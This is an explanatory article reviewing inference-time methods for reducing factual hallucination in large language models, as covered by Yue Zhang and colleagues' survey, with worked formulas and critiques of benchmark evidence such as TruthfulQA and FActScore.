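# Reducing hallucination at inference time: the review in Yue Zhang's survey

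## The survey and its case for fixing errors at inference time

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of text. ChatGPT is the best-known example. These models write fluently about almost anything, but some of what they write is false, such as a wrong date, a reference to a nonexistent article, or a treatment plan with no medical basis. Researchers call these errors hallucinations and have proposed dozens of ways to reduce them. Some change how developers train a model, while others leave the trained model unchanged and intervene as it produces an answer, a stage called inference.

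Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) reviewed both sorts in *Siren’s Song in the AI Ocean*. The lead author, Yue Zhang, was a student at Soochow University in China and did the work as an intern at the AI Lab of Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Three of the co-authors were also interns there, and most of the others were on its staff. The longest part of their chapter on remedies, section 5.4, covers inference, and a short section 5.5, "Other Methods", covers a few remaining methods.

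### What counts as a hallucination

Before chatbots, research on translation and summarization used "hallucination" to mean output that was nonsensical or unfaithful to the source text. Zhang and colleagues extend the term to three kinds of error. The first, input-conflicting hallucination, departs from what the user supplied, as when a user asks for a summary of a note about "my friend Hill" and the model writes about Lucas. The second, context-conflicting hallucination, contradicts the model's own earlier text, as when a passage about the commissioner of the NBA opens with Adam Silver and ends with Stern, his predecessor.

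The survey is mainly about fact-conflicting hallucination, in which a model's output contradicts facts about the world. In the survey's example, a model is asked who was the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal. It answers Queen Urraca of Castile, but the correct answer is Dulce of Barcelona. A reader can't spot the mistake from the question and reply alone, and has to know the answer already or look it up. Zhang and colleagues concentrate on this kind of hallucination because it does more damage in practical use and because there is no single authoritative reference to check an answer against.

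In 2023, the survey's definition of hallucination covered content unfaithful to established world knowledge. The version that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) published under the same title in *Computational Linguistics* adds content that such knowledge cannot verify. They concede that people disagree about this, but for the sake of a clear standard they count even an idea for a research paper, which is unverifiable and usually harmless. The wider definition makes some remedies look better, because removing every uncheckable claim now counts as reducing hallucination, even if some of the claims were true.

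### One token at a time

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the user's question, $x$, and the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$, and computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_\theta(y_t = v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A decoding rule then selects one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while sampling draws at random according to the probabilities. The new token joins the text and the calculation runs again, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

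$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the example of the Portuguese king, suppose the model gives "Urraca" a probability of 0.40 and "Dulce" 0.35 after the words "The mother of Afonso II was". These numbers are invented, and each name is treated as one token. Greedy decoding writes "Urraca", and "of Castile" follows naturally. Sampling would produce "Dulce" on some tries and "Urraca" on others. Neither method checks the sentence against a record of Portuguese royalty.

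Zhang and colleagues list a model's failure to go back and correct its earlier output among the causes of hallucination. They cite research in which models held to an early mistake and built further false statements on it, a pattern known as snowballing. They also attribute hallucination to the randomness of sampling, citing tests in which greedy decoding did better on several benchmarks.

### Why inference

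The survey groups the causes of hallucination and their remedies into four stages, the last of which is inference. The first is pre-training, when a model learns to predict text from the web. Meta trained Llama 2 on about two trillion tokens, too many for people to check, so developers rely on crude automatic filters to keep out false or outdated material.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on sample instructions paired with good answers. These collections are small enough to check by hand (one of them, LIMA, has 1,000 samples), but people don't always do so. When Zhang and colleagues looked through Alpaca, a widely used set of 52,000, they found a considerable number of hallucinated answers. A subtler problem arises when the sample answers contain facts that the model never picked up in pre-training, because the model then learns to answer confidently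 whether or not it knows the answer.

In the third stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to score answers the way people would, then adjust the first model toward high scores. The survey reproduces a scheme by the researcher John Schulman that gives +1 for a confident correct answer, +0.5 for a hedged correct one, 0 for "I don't know", −2 for a hedged mistake and −4 for a confident one. A confident answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$ on average, which is higher than the score for "I don't know" only when $p$ is above 0.8. Zhang and colleagues like the approach but warn that it can make a model too cautious, so that it refuses questions it could have answered.

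The remaining stage is inference, when the weights no longer change. Zhang and colleagues argue in one sentence that fixes at this stage "could be more cost-effective and controllable" than changes to training, and they say this is why most studies take this route. They give no cost figures. Their reasoning is presumably that someone who can't afford to retrain a model, or doesn't own it, can still add a fix to the finished model and remove it if it causes problems.

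But fixing errors at inference adds a cost to every answer instead of to one training run, which could be more expensive for a heavily used service. According to the survey, slow generation is already a burden before any searching or correcting begins. Many of the decoding fixes also need token probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model often don't share. The only gain quantified in the chapter on remedies comes from training. Reinforcement learning with synthetic examples of hallucination raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 on a truthfulness test from about 30% to 60%. The case for fixing errors at inference therefore rests on convenience, and the survey doesn't settle whether these fixes work better than retraining.

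### Three versions and a journal article

Zhang and colleagues posted the first version of the survey on September 3, 2023, and the field was moving so fast that this version was out of date within the month. Two methods that people now routinely mention in this area came out too late to be included. DoLa is a decoding rule that compares predictions from different layers of a model, and in Chain-of-Verification, a model writes and answers questions to check its own reply. The second version, from September 24, includes both.

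The journal received the manuscript a year later, accepted it in June 2025 and printed it that December. The article adds one more decoding method, ICD, which penalizes tokens favored by a deliberately weakened model. It also moves three topics from "Other Methods" to section 5.4: debate between several models, prompt wording, and reading a model's internal states. Section 5.5 still covers a system that asks users to clarify their questions, along with some changes to model architecture. A third preprint, from September 2025, includes a paragraph, missing from the journal article, in which Zhang and colleagues report that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, are much better than earlier models at matching their confidence to their accuracy.

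The article is dated 2025, but its table of systems that draw on outside knowledge lists eleven, all from 2023 or earlier, and the decoding methods it describes are all that old too. The chapter on testing was updated more, with its list of benchmarks growing from six to fourteen.

### How the survey handles evidence

Section 5.4 describes results in words. One technique brings "a substantial performance improvement", another "can effectively mitigate hallucination", and a third "has been proven to effectively improve truthfulness". Zhang and colleagues don't report how large the improvements were, on which models, or against what baselines. Their table of outside-knowledge systems has columns for timing, source of knowledge and task, but none for outcome.

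The survey also never compares the fixes under common conditions. This lack of comparison is harder to repair than the missing numbers, because the original experiments used different models, questions and scoring methods. For example, a ten-point gain for a weak model on trivia can't be ranked against a five-point gain for a strong model on biographies.

The journal article includes a table of scores for nine models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, on three benchmarks. Of its 27 cells, 12 are blank, and only GPT-4 Turbo has a score on all three benchmarks. The table doesn't show whether any fix works, because no model appears both with and without one.

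Zhang and colleagues write that they chose papers for novel insights, robust experimental results or reliable evaluation methods. These criteria are sensible for a readable overview, but they probably left out methods that were tried and failed. The survey is a good guide to what people had attempted by late 2023, though readers would need the original papers to judge how much any of it helped.

### TruthfulQA and FActScore

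Many of those papers report their gains on one of two tests. The older is *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions in 38 categories, from health to conspiracy theories. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the questions to elicit what they call imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that a model is likely to produce because people often write them. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a model trained on enough web text may answer that you will have seven years of bad luck.

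To build the set, Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, and threw out those it consistently got right, which left 437. They used this experience to write another 380, which they did not screen. The test is therefore deliberately hard, especially for GPT-3. The best model they tried was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family, as one would expect if larger models were better at reproducing popular errors.

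An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would score 100%. For this reason, Lin and colleagues also judge whether an answer is informative. The model with 58% truthful answers was both truthful and informative only 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the person.

There is a multiple-choice version as well, in which the model writes nothing. The experimenter computes how probable the model makes each of the listed true and false answers, and the score for a question is the true answers' share of the total:

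$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{a \in \text{true}} p_\theta(a \mid x)}{\sum_{a \in \text{true}} p_\theta(a \mid x) + \sum_{a \in \text{false}} p_\theta(a \mid x)}$$

A fix can raise this number even if no one has checked whether the model writes better answers, so it matters which version a paper used. Small gains may also reflect chance, since with 817 questions, a truthfulness rate near 50% has a sampling margin of about 3.4 percentage points either way. Lin and colleagues intended the test for models that had never been tuned on its questions, and they suspected that even showing a model a few examples first would make its score overstate its truthfulness elsewhere.

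TruthfulQA deals in short answers. For longer text, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked models for biographies and split each one into atomic facts, short statements that carry one piece of information apiece. The score is the share of those facts that a chosen source, here Wikipedia, supports. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the measure, keeps the same two steps of extraction and checking. If $A_y$ is the list of atomic facts in a biography $y$, and $C$ is the source, then

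$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

and a model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it responds to. With human annotators checking biographies of 183 people, ChatGPT scored 58.3%. Its typical biography had about 35 atomic facts, so 14 or 15 of them were unsupported or beside the point. PerplexityAI, which has a search engine attached, reached 71.5%. Scores fell steeply for obscure people, in ChatGPT's case from 80% to 16%.

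An "unsupported" fact is not necessarily false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts and found that nearly a quarter were labeled that way mostly because evidence was missing, as when an actor's page didn't mention a film. Another 10% were annotators' mistakes. Every fact also has equal weight, so a wrong profession lowers the score no more than a wrong minor award.

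The average leaves out refusals, and ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts. If each refusal had counted as zero, its score would have been 50.0%. The measure also doesn't penalize a short biography for what it omits. A fix can therefore score well on FActScore, as on TruthfulQA's truthfulness rate, just by getting the model to say less.

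## Decoding rules and edits to a model's activations

Most of the first remedies in section 5.4 change the decoding rule, and one edits the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it processes text. None of them searches for information, so they can help only when the right answer is already in the model's weights or in a document someone has supplied.

### Sampling with less randomness

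Greedy decoding tends to produce dull, repetitive text, so many systems use nucleus (top-p) sampling instead. It ranks the possible next tokens, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a threshold $p$, such as 0.9, and draws one of them at random.

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, measured how much the randomness of sampling increases factual errors. They had models continue a sentence, then counted how many of the names, dates and similar items in the continuation were missing from the relevant Wikipedia page. When the sentence was true, a model with 1.3 billion weights had an error rate of 52.4% with top-p at 0.9 and 39.9% with greedy decoding. But about a third of the greedy continuations got stuck repeating themselves, compared with 0.2% of the sampled ones.

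Their compromise, factual-nucleus sampling, assumes that randomness does more harm late in a sentence. "Samuel Witwer's father is" can't be false yet, but the next few words can make it so. The threshold therefore shrinks as the sentence proceeds:

$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\ p\,\lambda^{t-1}\}$$

$t$ is the token's position in the sentence, $\lambda$ sets the rate of decay, and $\omega$ is the floor. With $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\omega = 0.3$, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token and 0.59 for the fifth, and it reaches the floor at the twelfth. It returns to 0.9 after a full stop. With these settings, the error rate was 42.1%, and only 7.1% of continuations got stuck.

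The method keeps most of greedy decoding's accuracy and produces much livelier text, but it isn't noticeably more accurate than greedy decoding. Greedy decoding removes the randomness but still makes errors, with an error rate of 20.9% for a model with 530 billion weights. Further training on Wikipedia, with each sentence labeled by topic and extra weight on its second half, helped far more, reducing the small model's error rate from 42.1% to 23.6% under the same sampling rule.

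### With and without the document

A model can also give a wrong answer when the right one is in its prompt. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which LLaMA, Meta's predecessor to Llama 2, receives a document that lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many World Cups Argentina has won, the model answers "Two", which was correct until December 2022.

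Their fix is context-aware decoding, or CAD. At each step the model runs twice, once with the document $c$ and once without it, and CAD combines the two logits for each token $v$:

$$\text{score}(v) = (1+\alpha)\, z_v(c, x, y_{<t}) - \alpha\, z_v(x, y_{<t})$$

The usual formula then turns these scores into probabilities. If $\alpha$ is 0, this is ordinary decoding. Because a logit is a log-probability plus a constant, the rule amounts to

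$$\tilde p(v) \propto \frac{p(v \mid c, x, y_{<t})^{1+\alpha}}{p(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{\alpha}}$$

In an invented example, "Three" has a probability of 0.45 with the document and 0.10 without it, while "Two" has 0.55 and 0.90. Greedy decoding with the document still wrongly picks "Two". At $\alpha = 1$, "Three" scores $0.45^2/0.10 = 2.025$ and "Two" scores $0.55^2/0.90 \approx 0.336$. Dividing by the total gives "Three" a probability of about 0.86. CAD ranks "Three" first because the document makes it 4.5 times as likely.

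The same arithmetic can overturn a correct answer. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.95 without the document and 0.80 with it, while a wrong token rises from 0.05 to 0.20. The correct token is far more likely in both cases, but CAD scores it $0.80^2/0.95 \approx 0.67$ and the wrong token $0.20^2/0.05 = 0.80$, so it ranks the wrong token first.

Shi and colleagues tested CAD on eight models from four families: OPT, GPT-Neo, LLaMA and FLAN-T5. All eight wrote more faithful news summaries with it. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, LLaMA-30B's score on an automatic measure of factual consistency rose from 76.8 to 87.8. The largest gains were on NQ-Swap, a set of questions paired with documents in which the correct answer has been replaced by a random name. LLaMA-30B gave the replacement 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with CAD.

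But on NQ-Swap a model scores by repeating what the document says, which is usually false. CAD makes a model faithful to its document, so whether the answer is true depends on the document. CAD also helped less when a model already followed its document closely. The larger FLAN-T5, an instruction-trained model, scored 73.0% on NQ-Swap without CAD and 77.1% with it. On the same kind of question with unaltered documents, CAD lowered its score from 85.5% to 82.5%, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the model's earlier training on that dataset.

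Current models are more like FLAN-T5 in this respect. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, retested CAD on two sizes of Llama 3.1 and on Ministral 3, a small model from Mistral. They used ten question sets and had GPT-4o mini judge whether the answers were right. On all three models, CAD beat simply putting the document in the prompt on only one set, NQ-Swap. Under strict word-for-word scoring, it lost on NQ-Swap too but did better on some of the other sets.

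Context-aware decoding (CAD) did worst with documents that contained a plausible wrong answer. When asked when the United States normalized relations with China, a model correctly answered January 1, 1979 from memory. Given a passage that mentioned a 1978 announcement, it answered "1978", with or without CAD. On questions of this kind, the smaller Llama got 60.4% right with no document, 36.2% with a document, and 11.4% with both a document and CAD, by word-for-word scoring.

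Tao and Agrawal were promoting a rival method, and their prompt told models to use "only the references above", so models that followed a misleading passage were partly following instructions. At each token, their method usually chooses either the prediction made with the document or the one made without it, and it blends the two for only 1 to 2% of tokens. As scored by GPT-4o mini, it beat plain prompting on the smaller Llama by less than a point on most datasets. This kind of contrast seems to have little left to correct in a recent model that already uses the documents it is given.

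### Contrasting layers, or a worse copy

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) works without a document. A model such as LLaMA-7B passes its activations through 32 layers, and normally only the last layer's output is turned into token probabilities. *DoLa* applies the same final step to earlier layers, to see what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. Predictions for easy words such as "was" and "the" settled by the middle layers, while those for names and dates kept changing almost to the end. For example, when the model is asked for the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" looks likely at every layer, but the probability of "Olympia", the correct answer, rises only in the later ones.

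DoLa favors tokens that gain in this way. If $q_N$ is the final layer's probability and $q_M$ an earlier layer's, then

$$\text{score}(v) = \log q_N(v) - \log q_M(v) \quad \text{if } q_N(v) \ge 0.1 \max_u q_N(u)$$

and every other token is out of the running. Without this condition, an absurd token that went from one in a billion to one in a million would get an enormous score. The earlier layer $M$ can change from token to token. DoLa compares the final layer with every second layer in a chosen band and picks the one whose predictions differ most, using a standard measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. Chuang and colleagues chose the band by trial on sample questions. A late band worked best for TruthfulQA and an early one for their other main tests, so the method needs some tuning for each job.

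On TruthfulQA's written answers, they report these percentages for LLaMA before and after DoLa:

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.4 → 42.1 | 96.3 → 98.3 | 26.9 → 40.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 38.8 → 48.8 | 93.6 → 94.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 |
| LLaMA-33B | 62.5 → 56.4 | 69.0 → 92.4 | 31.7 → 49.1 |
| LLaMA-65B | 50.2 → 54.3 | 84.5 → 94.7 | 34.8 → 49.2 |

DoLa raises the combined score, which rewards answers that are both truthful and informative, by 12 to 17 points, the paper's headline result. The 33B model became six points less truthful, although Chuang and colleagues write that DoLa consistently improves truthfulness. Its combined score rose the most because it replied "I have no comment" to 8% of the questions instead of 38%. Answering more questions may well help users, but it didn't reduce false statements.

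The multiple-choice results are also uneven. For the 65B model, the true answers' share of the probability rose from 46.9% to 64.6%, but the model ranked the best answer first only slightly more often (31.1% of the time, up from 30.8%). On FACTOR, where a model has to pick the accurate continuation of a passage, the gains ranged from 0.2 to 3.7 points. On math word problems, results ranged from a small loss to a gain of 2.8 points. DoLa slows generation by only 1 to 8%, but it can't correct anything false that the model learned in training.

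Zhang's own later method, induce-then-contrast decoding (ICD), replaces the earlier layer with a deliberately worse model. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, make this weak model by inducing hallucinations, either through training on false material or through a prompt. In outline, the score is

$$\text{score}(v) = \log p_\theta(v) - \log p_{\text{weak}}(v)$$

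so a token that the weak model particularly likes loses ground. The idea depends on the weak model making the same mistakes as the original, only more often. If it makes different ones, the subtraction penalizes errors that the original was never going to commit. *HICD* (2025), which proposes another way to induce the errors, objects that no one had validated whether induced hallucinations were plausible or useful for contrast. *DHI* (2026) also keeps the subtraction, but makes its weak model from factual data by changing the training objective. The survey's journal version has one sentence on ICD and no results, although all four of ICD's authors are also authors of the survey.

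### Shifting activations

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduces ITI, a method that edits the activations of attention heads, which are small units in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 of these heads.

To find the useful ones, Li and colleagues ran the model on TruthfulQA's questions paired with their listed true and false answers, 5,918 pairs in all, and recorded what each head computed at the last token. For every head they then trained a probe, a simple classifier that guesses from those numbers whether the answer is true. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was right 83.3% of the time. They kept the 48 best heads and, while the model wrote, shifted each one's activations $x_h$ by a fixed amount at every token:

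$$x_h' = x_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

The direction $\theta_h$ points from the head's average activation on false answers to its average on true ones. $\sigma_h$ is how much the head's activations typically vary along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit.

ITI doubled the combined TruthfulQA score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. It raised the score of Vicuna, a similar model, from 51.5% to 74.0%. Li and colleagues used half of the questions to find the directions and the other half to score the model. With only 5% of the questions, ITI raised plain LLaMA-7B from 30.5% to 43.5%. But putting sample questions and answers in the prompt, also drawn from 5% of the test, raised the score to 49.5%, and adding ITI to the prompt raised it by only another two points.

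ITI takes almost no extra computing time, because the shift is a constant. Li and colleagues built it permanently into a copy of Llama 2, which makes it an edit to the weights. But ITI makes the model less helpful. As the shift gets stronger, the model outputs "I have no comment" more often, and beyond a certain strength the combined score falls. With ITI, 88.6% of Vicuna's answers were truthful, but its combined score was nearly 15 points lower, compared with a gap of four points before ITI.

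### Whether the model "knows"

SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell proposed in 2023, reads a model's activations without changing them. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a classifier attached to the model's hidden layers that judges whether a statement is true. It can flag a false statement but not correct it. Zhang and colleagues take SAPLMA and ITI as signs that models might "know" when they are wrong, and that their errors may come more from how they generate text than from what they have stored.

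Li and colleagues make a similar case, citing a gap of about 40 percentage points between the accuracy of a probe on LLaMA-7B and that of the model's own answers. The comparison favors the probe because it only classifies answers as true or false, and guessing would be right about half the time, while the model has to write an answer. The probe was also trained on examples labeled by people, and it could have learned a feature that correlates with truth in this test, such as whether an answer sounds like a popular saying.

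ITI is better evidence than a probe alone because shifting the activations changes what the model writes. A shift in a random direction did almost nothing, raising the combined score from 30.5% to 31.2%. So LLaMA's activations seem to contain information about truth that the model doesn't fully use in its answers. The evidence is weaker that generation is the main problem. Even with ITI, LLaMA-7B answered fewer than half the questions truthfully, and no shift will produce the name of Afonso II's mother if the model never learned it.

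### How much rests on TruthfulQA

The most prominent gains reported for DoLa and ITI come from one test, TruthfulQA, and from LLaMA or models built on it, though Chuang and colleagues also report that DoLa helped MPT-7B, an unrelated model. The evidence for factual-nucleus sampling and CAD doesn't depend on TruthfulQA. Lee and colleagues tested factual-nucleus sampling on different sizes of a single model family, and Shi and colleagues tested CAD on several families.

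One problem with relying on TruthfulQA is that both methods used some of its questions for tuning, ITI to find its directions and DoLa to choose its band of layers. Neither was scored on the same questions used to tune it, but those questions were similar to the scored ones, and Lin and colleagues intended the test for models that had not been tuned this way.

Refusals can also raise truthfulness scores. Chuang and colleagues also tested an older method that contrasts a large model with a small one, using LLaMA-33B and LLaMA-7B. Truthfulness rose from 62.5% to 81.5%, but the model was now answering "I have no comment" 63% of the time.

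TruthfulQA is also narrow. Li and colleagues stress that it covers common misconceptions, not truth in general. Larger models tended to do worse on it, but Lee and colleagues found that larger models got fewer names and dates wrong. Under top-p sampling, the error rate fell from 63.7% for their smallest model to 33.3% for their largest. A method that stops a model from repeating misconceptions may therefore not improve its accuracy on names and dates.

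Li and colleagues also tested ITI on other benchmarks without retuning it. LLaMA-7B improved from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad exam. In the first two, the model only had to rank a true answer above a false one that GPT-4 had made up. These gains of a few points, like DoLa's outside TruthfulQA, are a better guide to how either method would perform in practice than the doubling on TruthfulQA. They also come from models of early 2023. Tao and Agrawal's retest included neither DoLa nor ITI, but CAD did poorly in it, so such gains may not carry over to newer models.

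### Access to the model

Zhang and colleagues objected in 2023 that most decoding methods need token probabilities, and the objection still holds for some leading closed models. Tao and Agrawal could not run CAD on GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's interface did not expose the necessary logits.

Some methods require more access to the model than the survey suggests. DoLa needs the output of earlier layers, and ITI has to change activations partway through the computation, so outsiders couldn't use either one even if a company published every token probability. Chain-of-Verification, which the survey also lists under decoding, is an exception because it works through text alone.

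Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, remove the obstacle. Tao and Agrawal had full access to Ministral 3 and to two versions of Llama 3.1, a small one and one with 70 billion weights. Someone who runs such a model can apply any method in this group if they have the hardware and the skill to change how the model generates text. People who use a closed model through an app or a paid interface have to rely on the company to do it.

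## Retrieval and other outside knowledge

Outside knowledge can supply facts that a model never learned. It enters the prompt as ordinary text, so this remedy works even on a closed model. Zhang and colleagues describe two steps, acquiring the knowledge and using it. Of the eleven systems in the survey's table, five add the knowledge to the prompt before the model answers, and six use it afterwards to correct a draft.

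### Finding the material

Most of these systems search a body of text, such as Wikipedia, a database or the whole web. A retriever ranks passages by how well they match the question. Sparse retrievers, such as the widely used BM25, match words. Dense retrievers convert the question and each passage into lists of numbers and compare the lists, so they can link "mother" to a passage that has only "son of". An ordinary search engine can also serve as the retriever.

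Other tools supply different kinds of evidence. FacTool, a system in the survey, runs generated code to see whether it works and searches Google Scholar to check a literature review.

### Documents before the answer

The simplest way to use a document is to paste it into the prompt with the question. For the question about Afonso II's mother, the retriever might return a paragraph that names his parents, and the model would only have to pick out his mother's name. But it might instead return a paragraph about his marriage. His wife was Urraca of Castile, so that paragraph could make the wrong answer in the survey's example more likely.

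Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured how often retrieval helps and how often it hurts. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, from facts in Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relationship and an object (such as Afonso II, mother, Dulce). They used each subject's monthly Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how much the web discusses it. They tested ten models from the GPT-Neo, OPT and GPT-3 families.

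Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular ones, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion weights got 15% right from memory, and text-davinci-003, the strongest version of GPT-3 in the test, got only 19%. Retrieval helped most with these questions. A GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion weights, given one retrieved paragraph, did better on them than text-davinci-003 did from memory.

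Across PopQA, a paragraph from Contriever, a dense retriever, raised text-davinci-003's accuracy by 7 points. This modest gain is the net result of larger changes in both directions. The table groups the questions by whether the model was right with and without the paragraph, and the brackets give the share of paragraphs that contained the correct answer.

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
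|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% (83%) | 10% (14%) |
| Wrong from memory | 17% (88%) | 49% (11%) |

Retrieval corrected 17% of the answers but turned another 10% from right to wrong. In those cases, the retriever had usually fetched a paragraph that didn't contain the answer. Most of these new errors were on questions about popular subjects, which the model could already answer without retrieval, so a bad paragraph could do more harm.

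A rule that always made the right choice between memory and retrieval would have scored 51% here. Mallen and colleagues approximate such a rule with Adaptive-Retrieval, which retrieves only for less popular subjects. For a question about subject $s$ and relationship $r$,

$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} \text{with a document} & \text{if } \text{popularity}(s) < \tau_r \\ \text{without one} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

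Adaptive-Retrieval used sample questions to set a separate popularity threshold $\tau_r$ for each relationship, because models recall some kinds of fact better than others. The best version, which had the model write its own background passage before answering questions about popular subjects, scored 46.5%, 5.3 points higher than the best method that treated all questions alike. Adaptive-Retrieval also roughly halved the cost of using GPT-3. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained little from it, since they needed a document for almost every question.

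The rule suits questions with one identifiable subject and a familiar relationship, the kind Mallen and colleagues used to build PopQA. They acknowledge that they haven't shown whether the results apply to questions people ask naturally.

### Correcting a draft

The other route starts from an answer the model has already written, such as "The mother of Afonso II was Queen Urraca of Castile." In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) built a system that researches and revises such drafts. Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, first writes questions that cover everything in the draft, such as "Who was the mother of Afonso II?" The system runs each question through Google Search, cuts the top five pages into four-sentence passages, and keeps the one most relevant to the question.

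PaLM then compares the answer the draft implies with the one the passage implies. If the draft implies Urraca and the passage implies Dulce, PaLM rewrites only the wrong part of the draft. If the two answers agree, it changes nothing. The reader gets the revised text and up to five of the passages as evidence.

Gao and colleagues measured attribution, the share of sentences that the evidence fully supports:

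$$\text{Attr}(y, A) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{s \in y} \text{AIS}(s, A)$$

Here $y$ is the revised text, $|y|$ is its number of sentences and $A$ is the evidence. Human annotators set $\text{AIS}(s,A)$ to 1 if the evidence fully supports sentence $s$, and to 0 otherwise. An editor could score 100% by replacing the draft with a copy of the evidence, so Gao and colleagues also measured preservation, or how much of the draft the editor kept. An edit that changed the draft's intent scored zero for preservation.

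*RARR* compares its method with EFEC, an earlier editing model trained on Wikipedia passages, on three kinds of drafts, with 150 of each. All figures are percentages.

| Drafts | Attribution, RARR | Preservation, RARR | Attribution, EFEC | Preservation, EFEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions | 35.4 → 43.4 | 83.1 | 35.4 → 48.3 | 10.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.5 → 31.5 | 84.6 | 24.5 → 51.7 | 3.8 |
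| Replies in a conversation | 13.2 → 28.3 | 78.1 | 13.2 → 48.7 | 23.7 |

EFEC achieved higher attribution largely by cutting, often reducing a whole passage to one sentence. *RARR* kept most of the text, but more than half of the sentences still lacked full support after its edits, partly because it tends to keep claims when it can't find evidence for them.

Gao and colleagues point out that attribution is also different from truth. One draft correctly stated that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC from 1988. *RARR* found a page promoting the show on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and changed NBC to MeTV. In another case, searching for a sentence that said California grows the most peaches returned an article supporting it, while searching for the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned one that named South Carolina. A draft naming either state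 could therefore get a full attribution score.

To see whether the edits made answers more accurate, Gao and colleagues had PaLM extract a short answer from each text before and after revision. On factual questions, accuracy rose by about 5%. On yes-or-no questions that required reasoning, it fell for every system they tested, by up to 2.6%. One draft argued that Homer Simpson can count to five on one hand because he has five fingers. *RARR* correctly changed the number to four but left the conclusion unchanged.

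### Feedback from tools

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) used a similar loop but evaluated it by whether the answers were correct. The model writes a first answer with its reasoning, then searches Google and reads up to 400 characters from the top page for each query. It then critiques and revises its answer, for up to three rounds.

They tried this on 500 questions from each of three question sets. ChatGPT's average score rose by 7.7 points on F1, a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. When they removed the search engine and had the model generate the evidence itself, ChatGPT gained only 2.3 points and text-davinci-003 gained nothing. Most of the improvement for factual questions therefore came from the search results.

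When the model searches also seems to matter. Gou and colleagues compared *CRITIC* with ReAct, a method that searches while the model is working out its first answer. On the trivia set, ChatGPT gave exactly the right answer 70.4% of the time with no search, 63.7% with ReAct and 75.1% with *CRITIC*. Mallen and colleagues found that retrieval can do harm on well-known subjects. Perhaps trivia questions concern such subjects, and a model that answers from memory first is less easily misled.

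For math problems, the tool was a Python interpreter, which ran the model's program and returned the result or an error message. Gou and colleagues conclude that outside feedback is crucial here too, but their ChatGPT results only weakly support this. On grade-school word problems, accuracy rose by 5.7 points with the interpreter and 4.5 without it. On problems about tables, it rose by 14 points with the interpreter and 12 without it. Most of the benefit therefore came from having the model review its program. On a third set of problems, text-davinci-003's accuracy fell by 3.3 points with or without the interpreter.

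### Checking while writing

Correcting a finished draft leaves time for an early mistake to produce more. Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, check each sentence before the model writes the next one. Their system picks out the key concepts in a sentence, such as names and dates, and scores each by its least probable token:

$$\text{score} = \min(p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n)$$

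The minimum works better than the average because a model unsure which president to name may give "Joe" a low probability and then "Biden" a very high one, which raises the average. For concepts with low scores, the model writes a yes-or-no question, searches the web with Bing, and answers the question from the results. In the paper's example, the model writes that the baseball pitcher Rick Mahler was born in Jupiter, Florida. The search results contradict this, so the model changes the place to Austin, Texas, and continues from the corrected sentence.

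Varshney and colleagues had text-davinci-003 write articles on 150 topics, and they labeled the first five sentences of each article by hand. With their method, the share of sentences containing a hallucination fell from 47.5% to 14.5%. In a separate detection test that checked every concept regardless of its score, web search caught 88% of the false concepts, compared with only 46% when the model answered the same questions from memory.

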